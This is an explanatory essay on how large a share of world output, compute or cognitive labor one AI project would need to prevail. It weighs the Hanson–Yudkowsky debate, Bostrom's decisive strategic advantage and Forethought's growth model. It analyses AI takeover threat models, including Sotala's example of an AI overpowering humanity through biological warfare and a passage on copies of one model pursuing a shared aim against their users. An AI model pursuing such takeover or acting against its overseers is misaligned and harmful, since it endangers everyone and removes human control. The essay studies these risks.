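# How large a share of world output or cognitive labor one AI project would need to prevail

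## What is being counted, and what it means to prevail

Since at least 2008, people who think about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over whether a single organization could take over the world by building AI that improves faster than everybody else's. In the usual scenario, a company that accounts for a tiny fraction of world output builds the best AI in existence and uses it for AI research. This produces a better AI, and after some rounds the company is ahead of its rivals and perhaps ahead of everyone else combined. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it likely that one project would pull ahead in this way unless extensive collaboration came first. The economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in the 2008 debate, reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and could not see how one small project could innovate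 faster than the rest of the world combined.

How large would the company have to be, and at what, before it could outweigh everyone else? The question stays vague until one says what the share is a share of, who holds it and whom the holder has to beat. ("Project" here covers any one organization that builds and runs its own AI systems, a state program as much as a company.)

### Four kinds of share

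World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Statisticians count value added, meaning a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so that the steel in a car is not counted twice. Cognitive labor is mental work, by people or by AI systems, adjusted for quality and speed, so an AI that does a week of an analyst's work in an hour supplies far more of it than the analyst does in the same hour. No statistical office measures cognitive labor, so any figure for a project's share of it depends on assumptions. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Physical capital means factories, machines, buildings, power plants and other durable equipment. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates the world's productive stock at about $400 trillion.

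A project can hold nearly all of one of these and nearly none of another. Forethought, a research organization, imagines a company that gains a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and eventually controls close to 100 percent of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. The company still owns hardly any of the world's factories. Even if it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, it would hold a quarter of one percent of the world's $400 trillion.

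Its share of world output would fall somewhere between those two figures, because production needs physical labor and machines as well as thought. The exact share would depend partly on prices. Forethought gives the example of a German manufacturer whose workers follow an American AI's instructions for building robots with their existing machines. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several compete, the manufacturer may keep most of the gain, although American AI does just as much of the thinking in both cases.

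A project's share of compute can also differ from its share of cognitive labor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project runs 10 percent of the world's AI chips and its software gets thirty times as much useful work out of each chip as anyone else's. It then produces 10 × 30 = 300 units of machine cognitive labor against 90 for all the others, or about 77 percent of the total. If the others obtain the same software, the project's share drops back to 10 percent, even though everyone has the same chips as before. A claim about cognitive labor therefore depends partly on how well a project keeps its methods secret, while a claim about chips or factories depends on this much less.

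### Who holds the share, and against whom

A country's share includes everything produced within its borders, much of which no single project there controls. A trading bloc can reach a large share by adding members. By Forethought's count, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and the United States alone produces about a quarter. But a bloc's members have to keep cooperating, and firms within a country compete to sell abroad what their government might prefer to keep at home. A company is much smaller, but Forethought thinks it is likely to be better coordinated than a country, and so more able to refuse trades that would help others catch up.

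All the copies of one AI model can also be counted as a unit, though a less familiar one. A developer can run many thousands of copies, and its customers may use them in offices and plants on every continent. As long as each copy does what its user asks, it makes sense to credit its work to that user. If the copies pursued some common aim of their own, they would form a single party with a very large share of cognitive labor, and national accounts would not show this. So a project might prevail by using its AI, but the AI might also prevail over the project.

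A lead over the nearest rival is much weaker than a lead over the rest of the world combined. If a project has 3 percent of the world's compute and its nearest competitor has 1 percent, the project has three times as much as that competitor, but the rest of the world together has 97 percent. News about an AI race is nearly always about the lead over the nearest rival. Hanson's doubt, like any claim about taking over the world by growth, concerns the project's position against everyone else combined.

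### Outgrowing and overpowering

To prevail is to reach a position from which the rest of the world, even acting together, could not stop the project. Bostrom calls what makes this possible a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so an actor could hold such an advantage and never use it. Dominating a single industry or country would not be enough. If an actor does use the advantage, the result may be what Bostrom calls a singleton, one agent or body that rules everything.

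A project could prevail by conquest or by outgrowing the world, which means growing faster until it produces more than everyone else combined. Forethought examines the second route, which is interesting partly because a country could take it without aggression and without breaking any international norm. The analysis deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily before this happened.

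A project overpowers the world if it can defeat everyone else's defenses, however much it produces. The AI-risk researcher Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI needs some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it, and that its edge may be fairly small if attack is easier than defense. In his example, an AI becomes better at biological warfare than people are at stopping it, has only moderate skill in logistics and production, and rebuilds afterwards with drone factories it bought legally. Such an AI need not out-produce anyone. It does need some physical capital, since an AI that depends on human-run power plants gains little by killing their operators.

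Outgrowing the world is thus not necessary for prevailing, and it may not be sufficient. A company producing more than half of world output would still be in some government's territory, and Forethought expects that government to have very strong national security reasons to step in well before that point. A threshold stated as a share of output applies to the growth route, and applying it to the other route would need further argument.

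### The vocabulary of growth

Output grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so it doubles in equal spans of time. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one's relative lead stays the same. An economy eight times the size of another today will still be eight times its size in a century.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the rate is proportional to size, for instance, an economy growing at 3 percent a year will be growing at 6 percent once it has doubled. Forethought expects something like this once AI can do physical as well as mental work, because output could then buy more labor, which would make more output. Forethought concedes that most economists expect no significant acceleration. The idea that half of world output is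 a threshold comes from superexponential growth, because a larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one on the same curve.

Local growth is a speed-up confined to one project, and global growth is a speed-up that the whole economy shares. Hanson accepts on Overcoming Bias that smarter machines may greatly raise growth rates everywhere, though unevenly. But he finds a "local explosion" implausible. In such an explosion, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would go within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

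Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. The length matters because everyone else keeps growing in the meantime. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubles every fifteen years, which is a little under 5 percent growth a year. At that pace, the rest of the world's economy would grow only about 0.4 percent during a one-month takeoff. It would quadruple during a thirty-year takeoff, which would also give others ample time to copy the leader.

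Bostrom marks three points in an AI system's progress. At the human baseline, the system matches one adult who has today's information sources and tools. At the crossover, its further improvement begins to come mainly from its own work rather than from outsiders' work on it. At the civilization baseline, it matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which is half of all cognitive labor if nobody else has significant AI, and less than half, possibly much less, if others do. Both baselines are defined by present-day capabilities, and Hanson infers from this that Bostrom pictures a project that keeps its discoveries to itself while the tools sold elsewhere barely improve.

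### Present sizes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October 2026 that world output for the year would be a little over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Of the two best-known companies whose main business is AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the larger revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It reported $16.96 billion to the US securities regulator, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is a rate of about $68 billion a year. The other, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

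| | Output or revenue per year | Relative to world output | Source of the dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | $128 trillion | 100% | Voronoi |
| United States | $32.64 trillion | 25.5% | Voronoi |
| China | $21.55 trillion | 16.8% | Voronoi |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.05% | Financial Express |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.04% | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's $10 billion, and world output that quarter was roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's revenue. Together, the two companies' revenue was less than a tenth of one percent of world output. The US economy is one and a half times the size of the next largest and about a third the size of all other economies combined.

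Each country's share of world output depends on how one converts currencies. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output this year at about $126 trillion at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is $11.7 trillion larger than that of the United States, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), which uses IMF data from October 2025. Anthropic's revenue would be 0.03 percent of world output on this measure.

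The comparison between the two companies is also rough. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

Revenue also overstates what a developer contributes to output, because it includes money paid to the owners of data centers. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was left after the cost of computing power and related infrastructure, according to people who heard its presentation to investors and spoke to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*). On that basis the company's own value added was perhaps $7 billion in the quarter, or 0.02 percent of world output. But revenue leaves out whatever the AI does inside the company. Anthropic had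 about 5,300 employees at the end of September and said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of that month's contributions to its code, according to Financial Express. Neither headcount nor revenue is a good measure of how much cognitive labor was done there.

Market value is a worse guide than either, because a valuation is a price for all the profits that investors hope for in future years, while world output is one year's production. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about 1 percent of $128 trillion, but it does not mean that the company produces 1 percent of world output.

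The nearest available figure for physical capital is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to spend through purchase contracts and leases, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. This is close to the $1 trillion in Forethought's thought experiment of the year before. But commitments to buy and rent over several years amount to much less than ownership, and even if Anthropic owned all of it, it would hold about 0.2 percent of the world's physical capital.

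All of these shares are tiny, but some have grown very fast. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, about one part in 290,000 of that year's world output, and roughly $4.6 billion in 2025, about one part in 26,000. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it is one part in 1,900. Revenue rose by about 47 percent in that quarter, after more than 140 percent in the quarter before. If it kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, it would pass half of today's world output in about four and a half years, though this is not a forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not rise between the end of September and the end of November, according to EconoTimes, and the company was nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter.

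## The argument that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world

In November 2008, Hanson put his doubt in the form of a business plan. On the blog he then shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It will carry on like this until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. What, Hanson asked, would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance? Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the exchange that followed, which ran to more than fifty posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.)

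Hanson thought one real person had come close to UberTool's plan. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubted a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

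### The steps of the argument

Hanson returned to the subject in his 2014 review of Bostrom and again in a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias. Together with the debate, they yield an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A project that might take over the world through a local explosion starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources.
2. To succeed, it must within hours to months become better than everyone else combined at innovating, at stealing, or at some mixture of the two.
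3. The rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can, and already looks for general methods that make innovation easier.
4. When better software makes it easier to write still better software, people outside the project gain nearly as much as people inside it.
5. A project can stop outsiders from building on its discoveries by keeping them secret, but it then gives up revenue that would help it grow.
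6. Ability at mental work comes from thousands of separate modules, and a small project cannot improve that many at once.
7. So a project that starts tiny cannot plausibly prevail through a local explosion.

The conclusion applies only to projects that start tiny and rise within months. Hanson gives no figure for "tiny", so the argument doesn't set a threshold. The conclusion would not cover a project that already did a tenth of the world's research, or one that had ten years to pull ahead.

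A tiny project would have to grow extremely fast to catch up with the rest of the world. A company of Anthropic's size has revenue equal to about 1/1,900 of world output. To draw level with everyone else in a month, it would have to double its output relative to the rest of the world about eleven times, or about once every three days. Output is only a rough stand-in for the ability to innovate.

In his 2014 review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a project cannot grow faster than the world if it cannot innovate faster than the world. This is too strong, because a small firm can grow very fast by using ideas that others discovered and taking over work that others used to do. Anthropic's share of world output rose more than tenfold between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and nobody supposes that the company out-innovated the rest of humanity in that time. But this kind of growth slows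 as a firm gets larger, because it has less left to borrow and take over. Hanson's claim is therefore much more plausible for a project that is already close to matching everyone else.

Let r₀ be the project's initial size relative to the rest of the world, and let g and h be the yearly growth rates of the project and of the rest. After t years the project's relative size is r = r₀ × e^((g − h)t), so the growth rates affect it only through their difference. If feedback raises both rates to the same level, the project's relative size does not change, however fast they grow.

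But "nearly as much" allows a difference. Suppose the project grows at 15 percent a year and the world at 5 percent. Starting from one part in 1,900, the project needs about 75 years to catch up. If feedback then makes both rates ten times as high, the difference rises from 10 points to 100 and the wait falls to about seven and a half years. Feedback that helps insiders and outsiders in the same proportion enlarges any growth advantage the project already had. That wait is still far longer than the hours or months in Hanson's scenario.

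Hanson argues that an innovation team usually sells access to its discoveries, which pays for new projects and lets others use what it has found. A project that keeps its discoveries secret forgoes this income. The choice is less stark for an AI developer, which can sell the use of a model to millions of customers without telling them how it made the model. The customers become more productive, so some of the gain spreads to others, but rivals do not automatically learn the method. The project then keeps much of its secret and most of its revenue. How well this works depends on how quickly rivals can work out the method for themselves.

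The claims about feedback, secrecy and modules all concern innovation, so theft needs a separate argument. In the 2017 post, Hanson relies on law, competition, social norms and politics, which already restrain firms and governments that are far more capable than any individual. He accepts that these might fail against a system that suddenly became more powerful than everyone else combined. These restraints are therefore a reason not to worry about ordinary AI systems that escape their owners' control, but they give little reason to think a local explosion could not happen.

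### Thousands of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" as a name for the ability to do many mental tasks well, rather than for a single quantity that a project could increase. In his view, brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules, or specialized parts, and a system that innovates well across many fields would need better versions of thousands of them. He thinks this is more innovation than a project on the scale of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the idea to insects, whose intelligence he thinks is largely the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated surroundings.

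Hanson also rejects some shortcuts, such as a better overall design. In nine years of AI research, until about 1994, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He rejects better software in general because he thinks most advances in software wait for cheaper hardware, which everyone can buy. He also doesn't think a team could gain much by specializing in innovation itself, because it would have to become better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. These judgments predate the present generation of AI, which offers much better tests of whether one method can improve many abilities at once.

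Hanson allows for exceptions. In the 2017 post he describes a second way a local explosion might start, in which a system reaches some natural threshold or benefits from such economies of scale that a larger system has abilities well out of proportion to its size. This would need no architectural insight, and the outcome would depend on how much larger the project's system was than everybody else's. He can also imagine a sudden gain from brain emulations, which are computer copies of individual human brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the value would arrive all at once when one finally worked. The gain would come from moving a lot of intelligence from people to machines, with the thousands of modules already in place.

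### The blacksmith and the perfect city

Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from two of Hanson's examples. In one, from his 2014 review, he asks the reader to imagine someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it will involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, then waves it about in the town square and orders everyone to bow down. This is silly because industry took thousands of inventions, exists in thousands of places and needs thousands of people to run it.

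The example is a good warning against picturing a broad economic change as one powerful object, but it does not establish that AI is a change of the same kind. The blacksmith was limited partly because he could be in only one place and needed other people to run the other forges. Copies of one AI model can run in many places at once and do much of the work for which industry needed thousands of workers. The comparison still holds for the inventions if AI needs thousands of separate ones, but that is the claim in dispute, and the example does not show that it is true.

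In the second example, from Overcoming Bias' *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson cites an estimate that land in and around New York, not counting buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The land is valuable mainly because of how people have organized themselves on it, though nobody understands very well how this organization works. If some very clever people discovered a deep theory of cities, they could design a perfect city, sell the land for trillions, and spend the money on improving the theory and building an unbeatable war machine. Hanson says nobody worries about this "city-ularity" because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well when people get a great many details right, and he thinks minds are like this too.

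The city example explains better than the blacksmith example why a sweeping redesign might disappoint. When thousands of parts depend on one another, a change that improves one may damage several others, and no designer knows enough to foresee this. But cities are also very hard to experiment on. A planner cannot build a thousand versions of New York and keep the one that works best, whereas an AI developer can do something like this with software. Trial and error could therefore improve an AI in ways no theory predicted, and much faster than it could improve a city. Hanson simply says that "there isn't" a super theory of minds. He may be right, but he wants the reader to draw this conclusion from the analogy, which does not prove it.

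### Why Yudkowsky expected a break with the past

Yudkowsky's main reply distinguishes whatever does the improving from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but cats did not improve natural selection. People used much the same brains to invent farming, science and computers. Sexual reproduction did improve evolution a little, and writing and science did the same for human thought. He thinks each of these opened a new era in which everything went faster. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite its own code would improve the improver at every step.

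If so, one cannot predict the AI's progress by extrapolating past economic growth, because that growth came from nearly unchanging brains, and the brain would now be changing too. Yudkowsky accepted such extrapolation for smaller changes. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could well believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. But he saw no reason why a self-improving AI should follow the one-month doubling time that Hanson had projected from earlier transitions.

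A few years later, Yudkowsky (2013) put the matter more formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

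For AI, the corresponding question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how soon. An AI that can rewrite its software or acquire more existing computers gets its return quickly, while one that has to wait for a new chip factory gets it late. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that k for the whole economy is slightly above 1 and that no single AI would matter much beside billions of people, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this. Yudkowsky's own evidence for a higher value is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is an extreme simplification, and evolution is very different from engineering.

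Hanson replied, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that this theory was new and untested, whereas he was relying on established social science about innovation. He pointed out that the theory could be checked against history, since it suggests that the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He also noted that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about how unevenly the gains from the transition would fall. This last objection is the most important one here, because an AI that improves its own code might make the whole world grow faster, and a further argument is needed to show why one project would gain and the others would not.

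### Precedents for a takeover

Yudkowsky's historical argument bears on inequality. He asked Hanson how Engelbart's case differed from the two cases in which, in Yudkowsky's view, something had taken over the world. These were the first replicator, meaning the first molecule that could copy itself, and the human brain. The first replicator had no competitors of its own kind, so nothing stopped its descendants from spreading over the planet.

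Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but he noted that farming and industry had produced much smaller differences between winners and losers. He thought the main reason was that information had become much leakier. Neighbors could see what a successful farmer was doing and copy it. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Quality that depends on a few crucial choices widens it, for example, while shared technical standards and information leaks narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

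The replicator is weak evidence about companies because it had no rivals to out-innovate, while any AI project today has several. Human beings are a closer precedent, since other primates did exist. The two men agree that a lead grows when discoveries stay with the discoverer and shrinks when others can copy them, and this point is more useful than either precedent.

### Why leading countries do not run away

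In a section on what he calls locality, Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country is not vastly ahead of the next one, and further ahead every year, if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge. He answers that knowledge does not stay inside one country. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced, not because it was better at invention. Early humans, by contrast, drew steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because the genetic changes that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees.

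Whether an AI project is more like Australia or more like an early human depends on several conditions, and Yudkowsky describes the two extremes:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AI systems | Difficult, because designs differ too much | Easy, because designs are alike |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Discoveries | Mostly secret | Mostly for sale |
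| Source of an AI's improvement | A basic advance that no other project has, then its own work | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Those who fall behind | Drop much further back near the end | Catch up by acquiring cheaper knowledge |

The old argument for selling a discovery is that the seller gains more than by keeping it, as a novelist does by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers. But Yudkowsky points out that hedge funds keep their methods to themselves, and he thinks a project with a powerful enough discovery would do the same. If the discovery would soon let the project take over everything, no buyer could offer a price worth accepting.

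Speed can offset other conditions that favor a global takeoff. Yudkowsky supposes that the nearest competitor is seven days behind the leader. If ability doubles every fifteen years, which is Hanson's figure for the world economy, a week's lead puts the leader less than 0.1 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is about 18 percent ahead, and if it doubles every day, the leader is 2⁷ = 128 times ahead. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expects the world economy to double every month at the fastest once machines can do people's work. A week's lead would not be decisive at that rate, but it may be at the speeds Yudkowsky has in mind. Much of their disagreement over local growth is therefore about how fast growth can get. Even a 128-fold lead over the nearest rival would not put a project ahead of the rest of the world combined if it had several hundred rivals as strong as the nearest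 one.

Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme, mostly because he expected very large returns. But he conceded to Hanson that the rise of open-source chess programs had plainly sped up progress in chess software, because programmers could share their improvements. This and Hanson's arguments had moved him significantly toward thinking a global takeoff was possible. He also thought the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy, in which case extra money, computers and researchers could give one chosen project the lead it needed.

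He also warns that a "global" exchange of improvements might take place only among AI systems and leave people out, since nobody can copy a new algorithm into a human brain. No single project would have prevailed in that case, but most people alive today might be no better off than if one had.

### The crowded world, and nations against companies

A version of the argument associated with Paul Christiano, an American AI-safety researcher, relies on the number of competitors rather than the claim about modules. If AI that is good at AI research would be extremely valuable, many projects will be trying to build it, and somebody will have built a slightly worse version first. In a 2018 essay on the speed of takeoff, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first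 doubled in a single year. On this view, by the time a project had AI powerful enough for a local explosion, its rivals would have AI nearly as good, and the economy would already be growing at an unprecedented rate.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a similar world where many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. Each army would be limited by other armies that might oppose it, and each employer by other employers its workers could turn to. People dealing with clever AIs would have AI advisers of their own.

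According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, Christiano thinks a major nation could pull decisively ahead of the rest of the world but a company could not. This account is second-hand, but the figures for 2026 give some support to the distinction. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To match everyone else combined, it would have to grow about 2.9 times as large relative to them, which is a little over one and a half doublings. Anthropic would need about eleven doublings. A modest advantage in growth could close the gap for the country in a few decades, or in a few years if AI sped everything up. The company would need an extreme advantage, or a moderate one that lasted through a very large amount of growth.

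A nation can also protect its lead in ways a company cannot, by restricting exports, classifying research and stopping foreigners from buying its companies. No blacksmith ever ruled the world by inventing industry, but a few industrial countries came to rule much of it, even though the knowledge behind their factories was spreading.

However, the line between nations and companies is blurred, since a state program can be a project and a government could merge several companies into one. If Christiano is right that a nation could prevail, a project could too, provided a nation put enough of its resources behind it.

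### Where the boundary of a field lies

Comparing one project with "the rest of the world" is also difficult because most of the world is working on something else. If fifty people worldwide are working on a certain problem and thirty of them are at one start-up, the start-up does 60 percent of the work on that problem, though its share of the world's research is negligible. Start-ups often beat far larger companies by working on problems that few others have taken up. The rest of the world may be innovating as well as it can, but this does not hinder the start-up if the innovation is on other problems.

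Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias. He grants that progress in a narrow field is often lumpy, coming in a few large steps, but says progress in a wider field is much smoother because it combines the steps from many narrow ones. "Mental tasks" is a wider field than even energy, transport or shelter, so he would expect progress in it to be smoother still. A project that dominates a narrow field also does not usually dominate anything else. Engelbart's team, for example, was years ahead of nearly everyone in interactive computing but did not take over anything.

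The reply is sound for most narrow fields, but AI research may be an exception. It employs a small part of the world's workforce, yet its product may be able to do almost any mental work. If so, a project that did most of the world's AI research would soon have a large share of the world's mental work too. Hanson denies that this can happen because he thinks that intelligence has "no one place to improve it". Someone who expects one training method to raise many abilities together will conclude that a project needs a large share of AI research and only a tiny share of other work.

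Even if a project only has to out-innovate other AI researchers, and not farmers or film studios, the crowded-world argument still applies, because AI is no longer a neglected niche. Anthropic's spending commitments alone come to almost $900 billion, and it has several large competitors. A newcomer therefore lacks the start-up's usual advantage of working in an area that others neglect.

### Hanson's more recent remarks

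Hanson still expects AI to transform the world, but not through one project. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview given ten years after his book on brain emulations, *The Age of Em*, he says that more capable AIs will come to dominate and that everyone else will be at their mercy. He compares this with farmers replacing foragers and industrialists replacing farmers. He also expects trade, law, money and competition to last indefinitely. In this scenario a new kind of economy with many members dominates, which fits his earlier position that growth would be global. This could be as worrying as a local explosion.

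Hanson no longer writes mainly about AI. Only one of the twelve posts he published in *Overcoming Bias* in September and October 2026 has AI in its title ("Don't Other AIs"), and most of the others are about morality and cultural change.

### Which premises are empirical

Part of the argument is arithmetic. A company that produces a two-thousandth as much as the rest of the world combined cannot overtake it without growing much faster. A project's starting size is a matter of fact, and company accounts and national statistics give a fair idea of it.

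The claim that feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders can also be tested by comparing how much AI speeds up research at the company that built it with how much the version on sale speeds up research elsewhere. One could also measure how far the version on sale lags behind the company's internal version. The claim about secrecy depends on how much a developer can earn without giving away its methods and how soon rivals discover them anyway. Both can be measured, though developers have strong reasons not to publish the figures.

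Hanson's premise that ability consists of thousands of separate modules can be tested against the AI people actually build. The premise is wrong, or at least much too strong, if a single change in training or more computing power improves performance across many unrelated tasks, and it is right if each task needs its own long effort. Hanson could draw only on the software of his day, brains and cities as evidence.

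The premise that "the rest of the world is already trying the best it can" is harder to test, because nobody knows how fast the world could innovate if it tried differently. One can count the people, money and chips that others devote to a particular field, but the premise then becomes a claim about that field. This again raises the question of where to draw the field's boundary, which statistics alone can't settle because the answer depends on how far skill at AI research carries over to everything else.

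Yudkowsky's k is also empirical, but evidence for it is difficult to get in advance. Researchers can measure how much today's AI helps to build the next model, but his reply to Hanson depends on whether that return holds steady, rises or falls over many rounds, which they cannot yet measure.

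## Why half of world output is the threshold in a growth race

A project that leads because its research is better keeps its lead only while the research stays ahead. A leader might also pull away simply because it is bigger. Tom Davidson models this idea for countries in a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, and the claim that a leader needs more than half of world output comes from that model.

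### How size becomes speed

Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same shares of world output, so size gives a leader no advantage.

Forethought replaces the exponential with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output today, t is the number of years from now, and k is a constant that is the same for every economy (unrelated to Yudkowsky's neutron count). The curve solves the equation dY/dt = kY², which means that an economy's growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), which happens sooner for a larger economy. The infinity isn't meant literally, since the formula can only describe the years before some physical limit slows growth.

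Let world output today be 1, with the leader producing 0.6 and the rest of the world 0.4, and let k be 0.05. The leader then initially grows at 3 percent a year and the others at 2 percent. After 25 years the leader produces 75 percent of world output. Six years later it produces 90 percent, and two years after that, 99 percent. By then it is growing at almost 600 percent a year, while the rest of the world is growing at about 6 percent.

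The usual explanation for why a larger economy should grow faster is that ideas, unlike machines, can serve any number of users at once. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives the example of a solar panel design, which one factory can use without preventing another from using it. An economy that doubles its workers and machines but not its knowledge can build a second copy of every factory and double its output. If it doubles its knowledge as well, output more than doubles. Growth then accelerates, as long as output can buy more of every important input and new ideas do not become too hard to find.

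### Why the threshold is half

If countries did not trade or learn from one another, the largest economy would win the growth race, whatever its share of world output. Under hyperbolic growth, if China had no contact with the United States, its economy would stay below three times its present size, however large the American economy became.

But countries do trade, and Forethought argues that economies that trade with one another should count as one. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. Under the formula, the American economy would grow by only another 50 percent, while the rest of the world's would grow without limit.

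A leader with more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else. Since it doesn't need a deal, it can hold out for one that preserves its lead. Forethought doubts that a leader with less than half could reach a majority by striking favorable bargains with the bloc's members one at a time, since a country whose share would shrink toward zero without trade has little to threaten the others with. The natural bargain would leave everybody's share unchanged, and the United States has not gained a majority through trade in the past hundred years.

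The threshold is exactly half only because k is the same for everyone. A leader with a higher k would turn a given output into growth more effectively than the others, so it could start with less. Under hyperbolic growth, it wins if its k multiplied by its output exceeds the others' k multiplied by theirs. A leader whose k was three times the others' would need just over a quarter of world output. A company of Anthropic's size would need a k about 1,900 times as high. It would also have to keep that advantage until it had overtaken everyone else, and whether it could would depend on how quickly others can copy what it does.

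### How far a narrow majority has to grow

A leader that crosses the threshold is on course to dominate, but getting there can take an extremely long time. Forethought's essay does not calculate how long, so the figures below are derived from its formula.

Turning the formula upside down gives

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of every economy's output falls by the same amount, k, each year. The difference between two economies' reciprocals therefore never changes:

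1/Y(rest) − 1/Y(leader) = constant

If the leader starts with 60 percent of world output, the constant difference 1/Y(rest) − 1/Y(leader) is 1/0.4 − 1/0.6 = 0.833. When the leader reaches 99 percent, Y(rest) is Y(leader)/99, so the difference is 98/Y(leader). Setting this equal to 0.833 shows that the leader's output must reach about 118 times today's world output. For a starting share s, the required multiple is 98 × s(1 − s)/(2s − 1), which grows without limit as s falls toward one half because the denominator approaches zero.

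| Leader's starting share | Leader's output when it reaches 99% (world today = 1) | The same, if dY/dt = kY^1.5 | Leader's share when world output is 67 times today's (hyperbola) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 2,450 | 400,000 | 75% |
| 51% | 1,220 | 100,000 | 85% |
| 60% | 118 | 950 | 98% |
| 70% | 51 | 200 | 99% |

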